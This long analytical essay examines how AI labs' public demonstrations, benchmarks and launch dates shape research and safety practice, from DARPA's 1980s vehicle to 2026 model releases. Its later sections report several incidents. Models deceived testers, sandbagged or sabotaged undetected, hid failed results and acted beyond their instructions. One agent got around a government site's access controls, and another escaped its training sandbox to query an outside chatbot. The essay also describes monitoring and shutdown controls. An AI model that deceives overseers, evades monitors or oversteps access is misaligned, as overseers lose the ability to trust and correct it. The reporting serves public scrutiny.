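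None of the four cases clearly shows a demonstration starting a program from nothing. China, Google and OpenAI had already begun the relevant work, which is partly why they could respond so fast. The larger changes, such as the merger of Google's laboratories and OpenAI's return to open models, took four to seven months, and by then each company had other reasons for them. A new program that began because of a demonstration might take years to produce anything, and by then few people would connect it to the demonstration.

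For race theorists, a few weeks could matter because labs often test the finished model for dangers just before release. Moving staff also sets back the projects they leave, and how much this matters depends on the projects. The ones we know about from December 2025 were mostly commercial, and OpenAI had resumed work on advertising by mid-January.

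## Whether demonstrations decide what labs build and measure

A rival's launch usually speeds up work that a lab has already begun. A lab's own demonstrations could affect its work more deeply if managers decide what to build, and when, based on what will impress an audience. Historians have documented an unusually clear example of this showcase-driven development from the 1980s, when the US military funded a driverless vehicle.

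### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

In 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started a large computing program called Strategic Computing. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, sold the program in Washington by promising three military systems. He wanted target dates and milestones so politicians could see what they were paying for. Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office, thought research was too uncertain for such promises, but Cooper got the funding. One of the three was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-ton machine that the aerospace company Martin Marietta tested near Denver.

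The vehicle was supposed to combine technology from different laboratories, give university researchers somewhere to test their software, and pass a series of public demonstrations. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe how the demonstrations came to dominate the other two goals. In May 1985 the vehicle drove 1,016 meters in 1,060 seconds, slower than most people walk, but DARPA said it was 100 times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle. Six months later the vehicle had to reach 10 kilometers per hour, and DARPA then added a yearly preview to the schedule. Clint Kelly, who promoted the project at DARPA, invited reporters to watch, so any serious failure would have been public.

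Steering by camera proved far harder than expected. Shadows, patches of new asphalt and even glittering pebbles in the road confused the vision system. Martin Marietta increasingly worked only on the abilities the next milestone required. For instance, it used a program that ran quickly because it assumed the road was perfectly flat. A subcontractor's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't test it in a parking lot. The milestones also emphasized speed, so engineers neglected questions that are easier to study at low speed, such as how best to divide an image into its parts.

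In the two months before the June 1986 demonstration, the team ran more than 400 tests, which left little time to help university researchers try risky ideas on the vehicle. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University therefore built their own, a converted Chevrolet van named Navlab, which could fail without making the news. In early tests it moved at ten centimeters a second.

In November 1987, the Autonomous Land Vehicle averaged 14 kilometers per hour at its formal demonstration, 4 more than DARPA required. A review panel arrived the next day. One of its members, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon, praised Martin Marietta's work but called the program "too much demo-driven". DARPA soon dropped the demonstration milestones and canceled the program in April 1988. Carnegie Mellon kept working on Navlab, and a successor reached about 100 kilometers per hour on the highway.

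Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled the technology it was supposed to pull out of the laboratories. They have good evidence of how the engineers spent their time, but the demonstrations weren't the program's only problem. The Army had no requirement for robot vehicles, and for the first few years Martin Marietta's computers could not run the universities' software without a lot of extra work. Kanade also had an interest in the outcome, because his university had a competing vehicle. Still, in the summer of 1987, a team from the company Hughes used the vehicle for the first cross-country drive in which an autonomous vehicle chose its own route. FlightGlobal credits the project with helping lead to later ground robots.

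### A race in the desert

In March 2004, DARPA held the Grand Challenge, a public race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. It offered $1 million to the team with the fastest vehicle to finish within 10 hours. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after a little over 7 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and held a second race over 132 miles in October 2005. Five vehicles completed the course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

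*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) mentions the contest as an example of how public money for academic research has improved cars. The contest also helped start an industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving car project in 2009 with engineers who had competed against him, and the project later became the robotaxi company Waymo. Another contestant, David Hall, developed a spinning laser scanner that his company sold to later entrants and then to carmakers.

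The Grand Challenge was at least as public as the Autonomous Land Vehicle's demonstrations, so publicity alone can't explain why the earlier program narrowed its research. The most important difference is probably how much a single failure mattered. Martin Marietta had one vehicle, which represented the whole of Strategic Computing to Congress and the press, and it had to succeed every few months. In the Grand Challenge, DARPA set the rules and let many teams choose their own methods. When all 15 vehicles failed in 2004, DARPA offered more money. It also kept the route secret until two hours before the start, so no team could fit its software to a particular road. Martin Marietta, by contrast, had practiced on its own test track for months.

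However, the teams of 2005 also had satellite navigation, better laser scanners and much faster computers, and some could draw on two decades of research, including Navlab. The contest also narrowed their work. The desert course had no moving traffic, so teams had little reason to deal with other drivers until DARPA held an urban race in 2007.

### Twenty-seven versions of one model

A benchmark should have the same advantages as the desert race, because someone other than the contestants sets the tasks and the scoring. But these advantages shrink if a lab can enter many times in private and publish only its best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had done this on Arena, where voters compare answers without knowing which models wrote them.

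Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records, covering about 2 million of these comparisons and 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model privately before a launch and did not require them to publish every score. In March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions while preparing to release its Llama 4 models. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

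Private testing can raise a score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each version's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. One version is as likely to score too high as too low, but the best of several will probably have been lucky:

expected exaggeration ≈ 10 × (expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws).

If a lab tests several equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score, a standard error of 10 points inflates that score by an average of about 6 points for 2 versions, 15 for 10, and 20 for 27. An error of 10 points is realistic, because Arena gave margins of roughly 20 points on either side for the models that Singh and colleagues submitted. That inflation can matter, because 20 points was nearly the whole gap between the top four companies in March 2026.

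The researchers also tried this themselves by submitting two identical copies of a small model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations are less useful because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

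Arena's organizers replied that their policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, and that a company does not treat anyone unfairly by submitting more versions than another. They also objected to the simulations, arguing that versions of a model differ in quality and that a company that picks the best one gives people something they prefer. In the worked example, the extra 20 points are pure luck and would disappear if Arena scored the chosen version again using only new votes, but if one version is actually better, that part of its advantage would remain.

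But a version that people prefer in a short conversation may not be better at anything else. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on a set of questions resembling Arena's. When 70% of the training examples came from Arena, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while performance on other tasks improved little. A company that trained its models this way would climb the leaderboard without making them much more useful.

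Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, then released a different version that ranked much lower. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta's wish for a good score affected what it built as well as what it reported, though the tuned version was only a side project compared with the models it released.

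### Who pays for the test

OpenAI helped create one of the benchmarks it later used in a launch. In December 2024 it announced that o3, a new reasoning model, had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, compared with 2% or less for earlier models. Epoch AI had hired mathematicians to write the problems. Branford and Kraft point out that OpenAI had paid for this work, that the two organizations had agreed to keep the partnership secret until the o3 announcement, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its model on the problems.

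OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI kept some back for its own tests. Some of the mathematicians had not known who was funding them, and Epoch AI later admitted that it should have been more open. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The released model was a different version, and OpenAI had used more computing power in December, so the lower score doesn't show that the first one was false.

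Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and later models solved nearly all of them, so the ability would have come anyway. OpenAI also had a good reason to pay for the benchmark. Its models had nearly solved the older mathematics benchmarks, and few other organizations would have hired dozens of mathematicians to write harder ones. Still, the arrangement gave one competitor early access to the test, and the launch audience didn't know this, so it couldn't take it into account.

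ARC-AGI, which has featured in several OpenAI launches, is more independent. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the original version in 2019 as a set of colored-grid puzzles that are easy for people but were hard for programs at the time. A nonprofit foundation now runs the benchmark and keeps some of the tasks hidden. In December 2024 the foundation's president joined OpenAI's broadcast to announce that o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The foundation has since introduced two harder versions. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, requires players to work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

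GPT-6 Astra matched human performance on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI featured the result when it launched the model in September 2026. Stan reports that Greg Brockman told journalists, "Welcome to the AGI era" (*OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, 2026). Stan also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in its launch material that the model sometimes tries to evade human oversight. The ARC Prize Foundation's independence makes the score trustworthy, but the conclusion about AGI was Brockman's. When o3 did well on ARC-AGI in 2024, Chollet warned that passing the test did not amount to achieving AGI.

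The benchmark probably also influenced what OpenAI worked on, since OpenAI trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allow. But the foundation designs each new version around things that current models do badly, so a lab that wants a good score must get its models to do something they could not do before. This makes the benchmark more like the desert race than Martin Marietta's test track.

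### The case against benchmarks, and for them

Branford and Kraft think the problem goes beyond a few cases of gaming. A lab that tops a popular leaderboard gains prestige, citations and trust, so researchers everywhere have a reason to work on whatever that leaderboard measures. The most influential benchmarks come from a few elite institutions and mostly test models in English, so hardly anyone may notice excellent work on a less common language. As competing becomes more expensive, more of the rewards go to rich companies. Branford and Kraft regard this as a structural injustice, one that can arise from many reasonable decisions without anyone intending harm.

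Branford and Kraft also question whether benchmarks measure what people think they measure. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that found more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or did not define it. A little under half offered no argument or evidence that their tasks measured that ability. Branford and Kraft add that developers have tailored their methods to SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, and that OpenAI has published evidence that leading models had been trained on some of the material.

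These are good reasons to distrust a single score, but Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and keep outsiders away. Outsiders have often gained from benchmarks. Hinton and his two students were at a university when they won ImageNet in 2012 with a network trained on two graphics cards made for video games. Without a shared test, they would have had much more trouble convincing people that neural networks worked. Today, without benchmarks, customers, journalists and regulators would have to rely even more on the labs' own examples.

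The remedy Branford and Kraft suggest for neglected languages also depends on the influence of benchmarks. They expect that more researchers would work on these languages if the field treated performance in them as central. This is plausible, and it implies that a well-chosen benchmark can direct effort toward useful work.

Their skepticism about human-like reasoning has held up poorly. They advise readers to doubt claims of such reasoning because the companies making them stand to profit. But the companies did not exaggerate about mathematics, where models went from solving problems with known answers to settling questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

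### Mathematics as the favorite display

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high school students, gave labs a well-known standard to aim for. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported a score equivalent to a silver medal. Its main system worked in a formal language, so people had to translate the problems first, and it took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later, models from OpenAI and DeepMind worked in ordinary language within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. Each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

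The two labs then argued about when they should have announced their results. OpenAI, which had not entered officially and had three former medalists grade its answers, published its result on 19 July 2025, shortly after the closing ceremony. DeepMind, whose answers were graded by Olympiad officials, announced its score two days later. Some people involved with the Olympiad said the organizers had asked AI companies to wait a week so that the students could enjoy their success. Demis Hassabis said DeepMind had waited out of respect for the organizers' wishes. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that the lab had spoken to one organizer, who asked it only to wait until after the ceremony, and that nobody had told it about a week's delay.

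Those two days made no difference to either model, so the argument was about credit. A lab that announces first gets the headlines, although it would have better evidence if it waited for official grading. This encourages labs to rush their announcements even when the work itself is careful.

The results of late 2026 were much more important than the Olympiad. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had written out the whole argument in a form that let a program check every step. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that dozens of AI agents wrote it out in 11 days under one researcher.

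In October OpenAI published a faster way to multiply very large matrices, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method could do fundamentally better. Andreas Maier explains the result in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations. The best earlier methods needed about *n*^2.37, and many researchers had hoped for *n*^2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, also came out in November and was found with AI.

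On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude built a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026), Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

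Prestige is an obvious reason for labs to choose such problems. Few people can follow a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but anyone can understand that mathematicians had been looking for one for more than 160 years. The answers are also checkable, so people have less reason to suspect staging than with a robot video. And labs can publish mathematics freely, whereas they have restricted their recent findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

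Labs would have trained their models on a lot of mathematics even without a public audience, because checkable answers are also useful for training. Reasoning models improve through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and developers reward its successes. A program can grade millions of answers in mathematics or programming, but essays and business plans are harder to grade automatically.

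DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have been improving reasoning in general and then using mathematics to show their progress. If DeepMind had wanted only a medal, it could have kept improving its specialized Olympiad systems, but it switched to a version of Gemini, its general-purpose model. OpenAI also said that its 2025 model was not built for the Olympiad.

The decision to work on the famous problems is harder to explain this way. Somebody chose to spend staff time and computing power on them rather than on customers' work, and the direct benefits vary widely. Neither the Riemann hypothesis nor the invariant subspace problem has much immediate use outside mathematics. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations by a factor of about five if nothing else changed. But earlier methods of this kind had so much overhead that nobody used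 them in practice, and a proof that the exponent cannot go lower would not make any computation faster.

The Fermat project served a clearer purpose. Anthropic used it to learn how dozens of agents could work together for days, which customers also want for large software projects. The same techniques can help prove that a program does what its designers intended. Google DeepMind has benefited similarly from AlphaEvolve, a system it announced in May 2025 that searches for better algorithms. AlphaEvolve beat a record for multiplying small matrices that had stood since 1969. It also made an important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%.

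Mathematicians benefit too, whatever a lab's motives, because they can build on a correct proof long after the demonstration. The Autonomous Land Vehicle's flat-road program was useless once its demonstration ended. Mathematics is therefore a relatively harmless way to show off capability, although the labs have not published enough about their budgets for anyone to tell what they gave up to pursue it.

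### A number that users never see

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its progress that involved no famous problem and no product. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

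loss = −(average of ln *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where it would be about 50%.

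Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models. In that fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. OpenAI would have needed almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

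The acceleration may have an ordinary cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. Brockman had described the March 2026 model in much the same way. If this is right, the pace should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artifact. The post is skeptical of this, but notes that OpenAI admits the set of test text is small.

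The publication was an odd demonstration, because users never see a model's loss and outsiders can't check figures that OpenAI measured on its own private code. Pachocki wrote that competitors would get "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. He proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the post as "great and rare transparency". The post was also good publicity, since its chart included an unreleased model that was better than anything OpenAI sold.

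Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where Kaplan said he was "responding in kind". Competitors can evidently push each other toward openness as well as speed, at least when a disclosure shows how well a model predicts text without revealing how the lab built it. But the two curves can't show which lab is ahead, because loss depends on the test text and on how each company divides it into tokens.

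If loss became the basis for limits, it would also influence what labs build. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would give labs a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. A lab could then stay within the limit and publish nearly the same loss while its models became much more capable.

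## Whether the push to show results cuts into safety work

The limits on training that Pachocki proposed will help only if labs keep doing their safety checks when they are in a hurry. The push to show results could lead a lab to shorten its tests, publish a system card late or not at all, loosen its own rules, or move staff and computing power away from safety. But competition for customers who never watch a launch event could have the same effects, so we also need to ask how much a public launch date contributed to each case.

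A fixed date threatens testing in particular, because testing comes last. Suppose a lab plans to train a model for eight weeks and then test it for four weeks before a launch event. If training takes three extra weeks and the event can't move, the testers have only one week left. An overrun of less than 40% in training has cut testing time by 75%. A lab with no event might also feel rushed, but it could launch three weeks later without anybody noticing.

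### Less time for testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest example. In July, the Washington Post cited three unnamed people who said the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing procedure for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. An anonymous member of the testing team said the team had squeezed the tests into one week, which was enough time but not the best way to do it. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported that staff had nine days for the tests and worked 20 hours a day, because executives wanted to launch before Google's developer conference. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

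Almost all of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, but two newspapers heard similar accounts, and OpenAI did launch the model the day before the conference. A public date probably explains most of the rush, since competition alone would have given OpenAI a reason to launch soon, but not on that Monday.

It is less clear that the rush let a dangerous model through. The Journal's sources said a later analysis found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But OpenAI's system card, published 87 days after the launch, rated the model's persuasiveness as a medium risk, only just above low, and the other three kinds of catastrophic risk as low. The company's rules permitted the release of medium-risk models.

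In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups just days to test its most powerful models, down from several months, according to eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one recalled that they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient.

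Automation could make one week of testing as effective as 26, but the improvement would have to be very large. If testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular hidden danger in each week of work, they have about a 94% chance of finding it in 26 weeks. To match that in one week, automation would have to raise the weekly chance from 10% to 94%. Automated tests are good at repeating known attacks thousands of times, but people may still take a long time to notice a danger that nobody has thought of yet.

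METR reported that it received access to OpenAI's o3 three weeks before the release and tested the model in "a relatively short time". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Financial Times that the public deserved to know if the company was not keeping its promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for misuse.

A launch event can't explain why the tests of o3 were short. OpenAI had already demonstrated the model in December 2024, almost four months before its release, and used that broadcast to invite outside safety researchers to apply for early access, an opportunity they might not otherwise have had. The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition in general, and no conference or rival event obliged OpenAI to release o3 that week.

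### Staff and computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned two days after the launch of GPT-4o and gave his reasons publicly that Friday, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

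In July 2023 OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. Fortune later reported, citing half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Leike's statement is stronger evidence than most on this question because he signed it and had managed the team. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but his complaint matches the anonymous accounts.

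The shortage of computing power seems to have come from OpenAI's whole range of products rather than from GPT-4o alone, despite the timing of that launch. Leike wrote that the trouble had lasted for months and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for quite some time. A single launch could have used only a little of the missing computing power. The company's other demands included ChatGPT, which had well over 100 million weekly users.

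*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources toward safety during its August 2026 pause in frontier training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited as reasons its agents' attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of such concerns.

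When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it began monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever the model used tools on a customer's behalf, which it said had a "significant compute cost". Computing power was so scarce at the time that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was therefore turning away paying customers while it used computing power for monitoring, though it hasn't published figures that can be compared with the 20% it promised in 2023.

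### Late and missing system cards

Anyone can check when a lab released a model and when it published the system card, so this evidence doesn't depend on witnesses. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short card three weeks later, on 16 April. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the company considered the release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. But the public could use the model from the start, and Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish safety reports for significant new models. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter organized by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking a similar promise.

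Elon Musk's company xAI presented Grok 4 in a livestream on 9 July 2025 but did not publish its model card until 20 August, 42 days later. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and an Anthropic researcher made a similar complaint. Both worked for competitors, but they were right that xAI had not yet published a model card. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous abilities.

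A late card is therefore poor evidence that a lab skipped its tests. But people had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the results, and outside researchers couldn't point out gaps in the testing in time to affect the release. Launch dates may have contributed at both companies, since a lab can finish a video on time and leave the card for later. But xAI had also released Grok 3 without a card that February, so its problem looks more like a habit than a missed deadline. OpenAI said it published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because the model was not at the frontier.

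Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, so delaying the report is now riskier. OpenAI has published a separate document explaining how its safety practices meet this law and the European Union's rules.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its full system card on the same day. OpenAI's summary, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and sometimes it could also commit sabotage undetected.

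OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules in practice. Stan notes that the Financial Times described the launch as an attempt to retake the technical lead from Anthropic before a planned share sale. A card published on time lets outsiders see what a lab knew, but the lab still decides whether the results are good enough for release.

### Rules that depend on rivals

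Safety frameworks usually include conditions for halting development, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and management can accept or reject the advice.

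In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, ensure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

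The argument for such a clause is that if hackers can already use an unprotected model, a second lab prevents little harm by withholding a similar one. Anthropic put a comparable provision in a footnote to its policy in 2024. The argument against is that a single careless lab could lead all the others to lower their standards, and that the lab invoking the clause would judge for itself how dangerous the rival's system was. OpenAI's clause applies to a rival's release, so an impressive video would not be enough to trigger it. There is no public sign that OpenAI has used it.

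Anthropic's February 2026 revision went further. Its original 2023 policy required the company to pause training if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version still commits it to delaying a dangerous model, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It had also found that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are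 blazing ahead". In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review of some of them.

These are serious arguments, and a rule that a company could not follow would have protected nobody. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was less sympathetic. He told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that they might have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

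This change is documented in a published policy, and Anthropic made it in response to competition in general, not a particular launch. But the new wording makes rivals' demonstrations more important, because Anthropic's commitment to delay now depends on its perceived lead. The online experiment on falling behind offered only weak support for the idea that people take more risks when they trail a rival, yet Anthropic has written a version of that idea into its policy. A convincing launch by OpenAI or Google could release Anthropic from that commitment even if nothing about its own model had changed, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

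The Future of Life Institute also rates the labs. In its December 2025 index, a panel of independent experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe that humanity could not recover from.

These grades are low, but OpenAI's had risen from a C and Google DeepMind's from a C− since July, during a year of rapid launches. This is some evidence against a general decline in safety work. However, the panel could judge only what companies had published or told the institute, so a lab could earn a good grade for a well-written framework and then rush the tests. The grades also predate Anthropic's revision and OpenAI's pauses of 2026.

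### The model that OpenAI didn't launch

OpenAI announced well in advance that it would hold its developer conference, its biggest event of the year, on 29 September 2026. The day before the conference, Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that OpenAI had planned to launch a new flagship model, GPT-6.1 Astra, within days or weeks, aiming for October, but had dropped the release after researchers raised concerns during internal tests.

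Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive, in that it was not always honest about what it had done. It was also more likely to go beyond its instructions, for example by continuing without asking the user's permission or by using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is better evidence than most reports of rushed testing because OpenAI shelved a more capable model and a named official explained why, although the company did not publish the test results.

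At the conference, OpenAI instead showed its always-on agent, Dots, and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to 梁, Dots has its own browser and virtual computer in the cloud and can connect to business software. OpenAI advertised Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's price. The conference fell during an 11-day pause in OpenAI's training and testing of its most capable models. A lab can evidently go ahead with a scheduled public event during a safety pause, as long as it has something else ready to show.

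This decision was easier than the one OpenAI had faced over GPT-4o, partly because OpenAI had little catching up to do. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, and OpenAI had released two cheaper GPT-6 models the week before. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called this pace "breakneck speed". Releasing the model would also have been awkward, because on 24 September Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent had got around the access controls on a government health statistics site in June. According to 梁, OpenAI discovered this in August but did not report it until 10 September, in an ordinary email to a public inbox.

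Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the decision also became public the day before AI executives met President Trump. A company going into that meeting would have been glad to look careful. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI acted for show, since it had paused training more than a week earlier. On the day it confirmed that it had shelved the model, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that labs should have to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

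Outside experts mostly approved of OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it peculiar that anyone would debate whether to release it. He added that OpenAI had not disclosed enough for outsiders to judge how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of such decisions. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* had made the same complaint in April, describing OpenAI as "grading its own homework". In November OpenAI let four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, begin assessments from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

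OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for a better model. But the AI Security Institute found that the new model tended to hide failed results, which sounds a lot like the dishonesty that had stopped its predecessor. OpenAI hadn't eliminated the problem, though it may have reduced it enough to meet its own standard.

### What OpenAI said in November

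OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, explained the stricter requirements behind these delays and acknowledged that the requirements were slowing its releases. According to the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

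OpenAI wrote that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without internet access and monitors them constantly. These defenses partly failed on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. The incident led to the 11-day pause. OpenAI has since built a central control that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop its research models from producing output.

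The document also describes a danger that testing before a launch can't remove. Research sometimes involves larger groups of agents than customers would use, and the models may not have finished their safety training. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents it had set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A lab that wants to announce a solution to a famous problem may therefore have to run thousands of unreleased agents, and any accident would happen before the lab had a result to show.

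### What a bad launch costs

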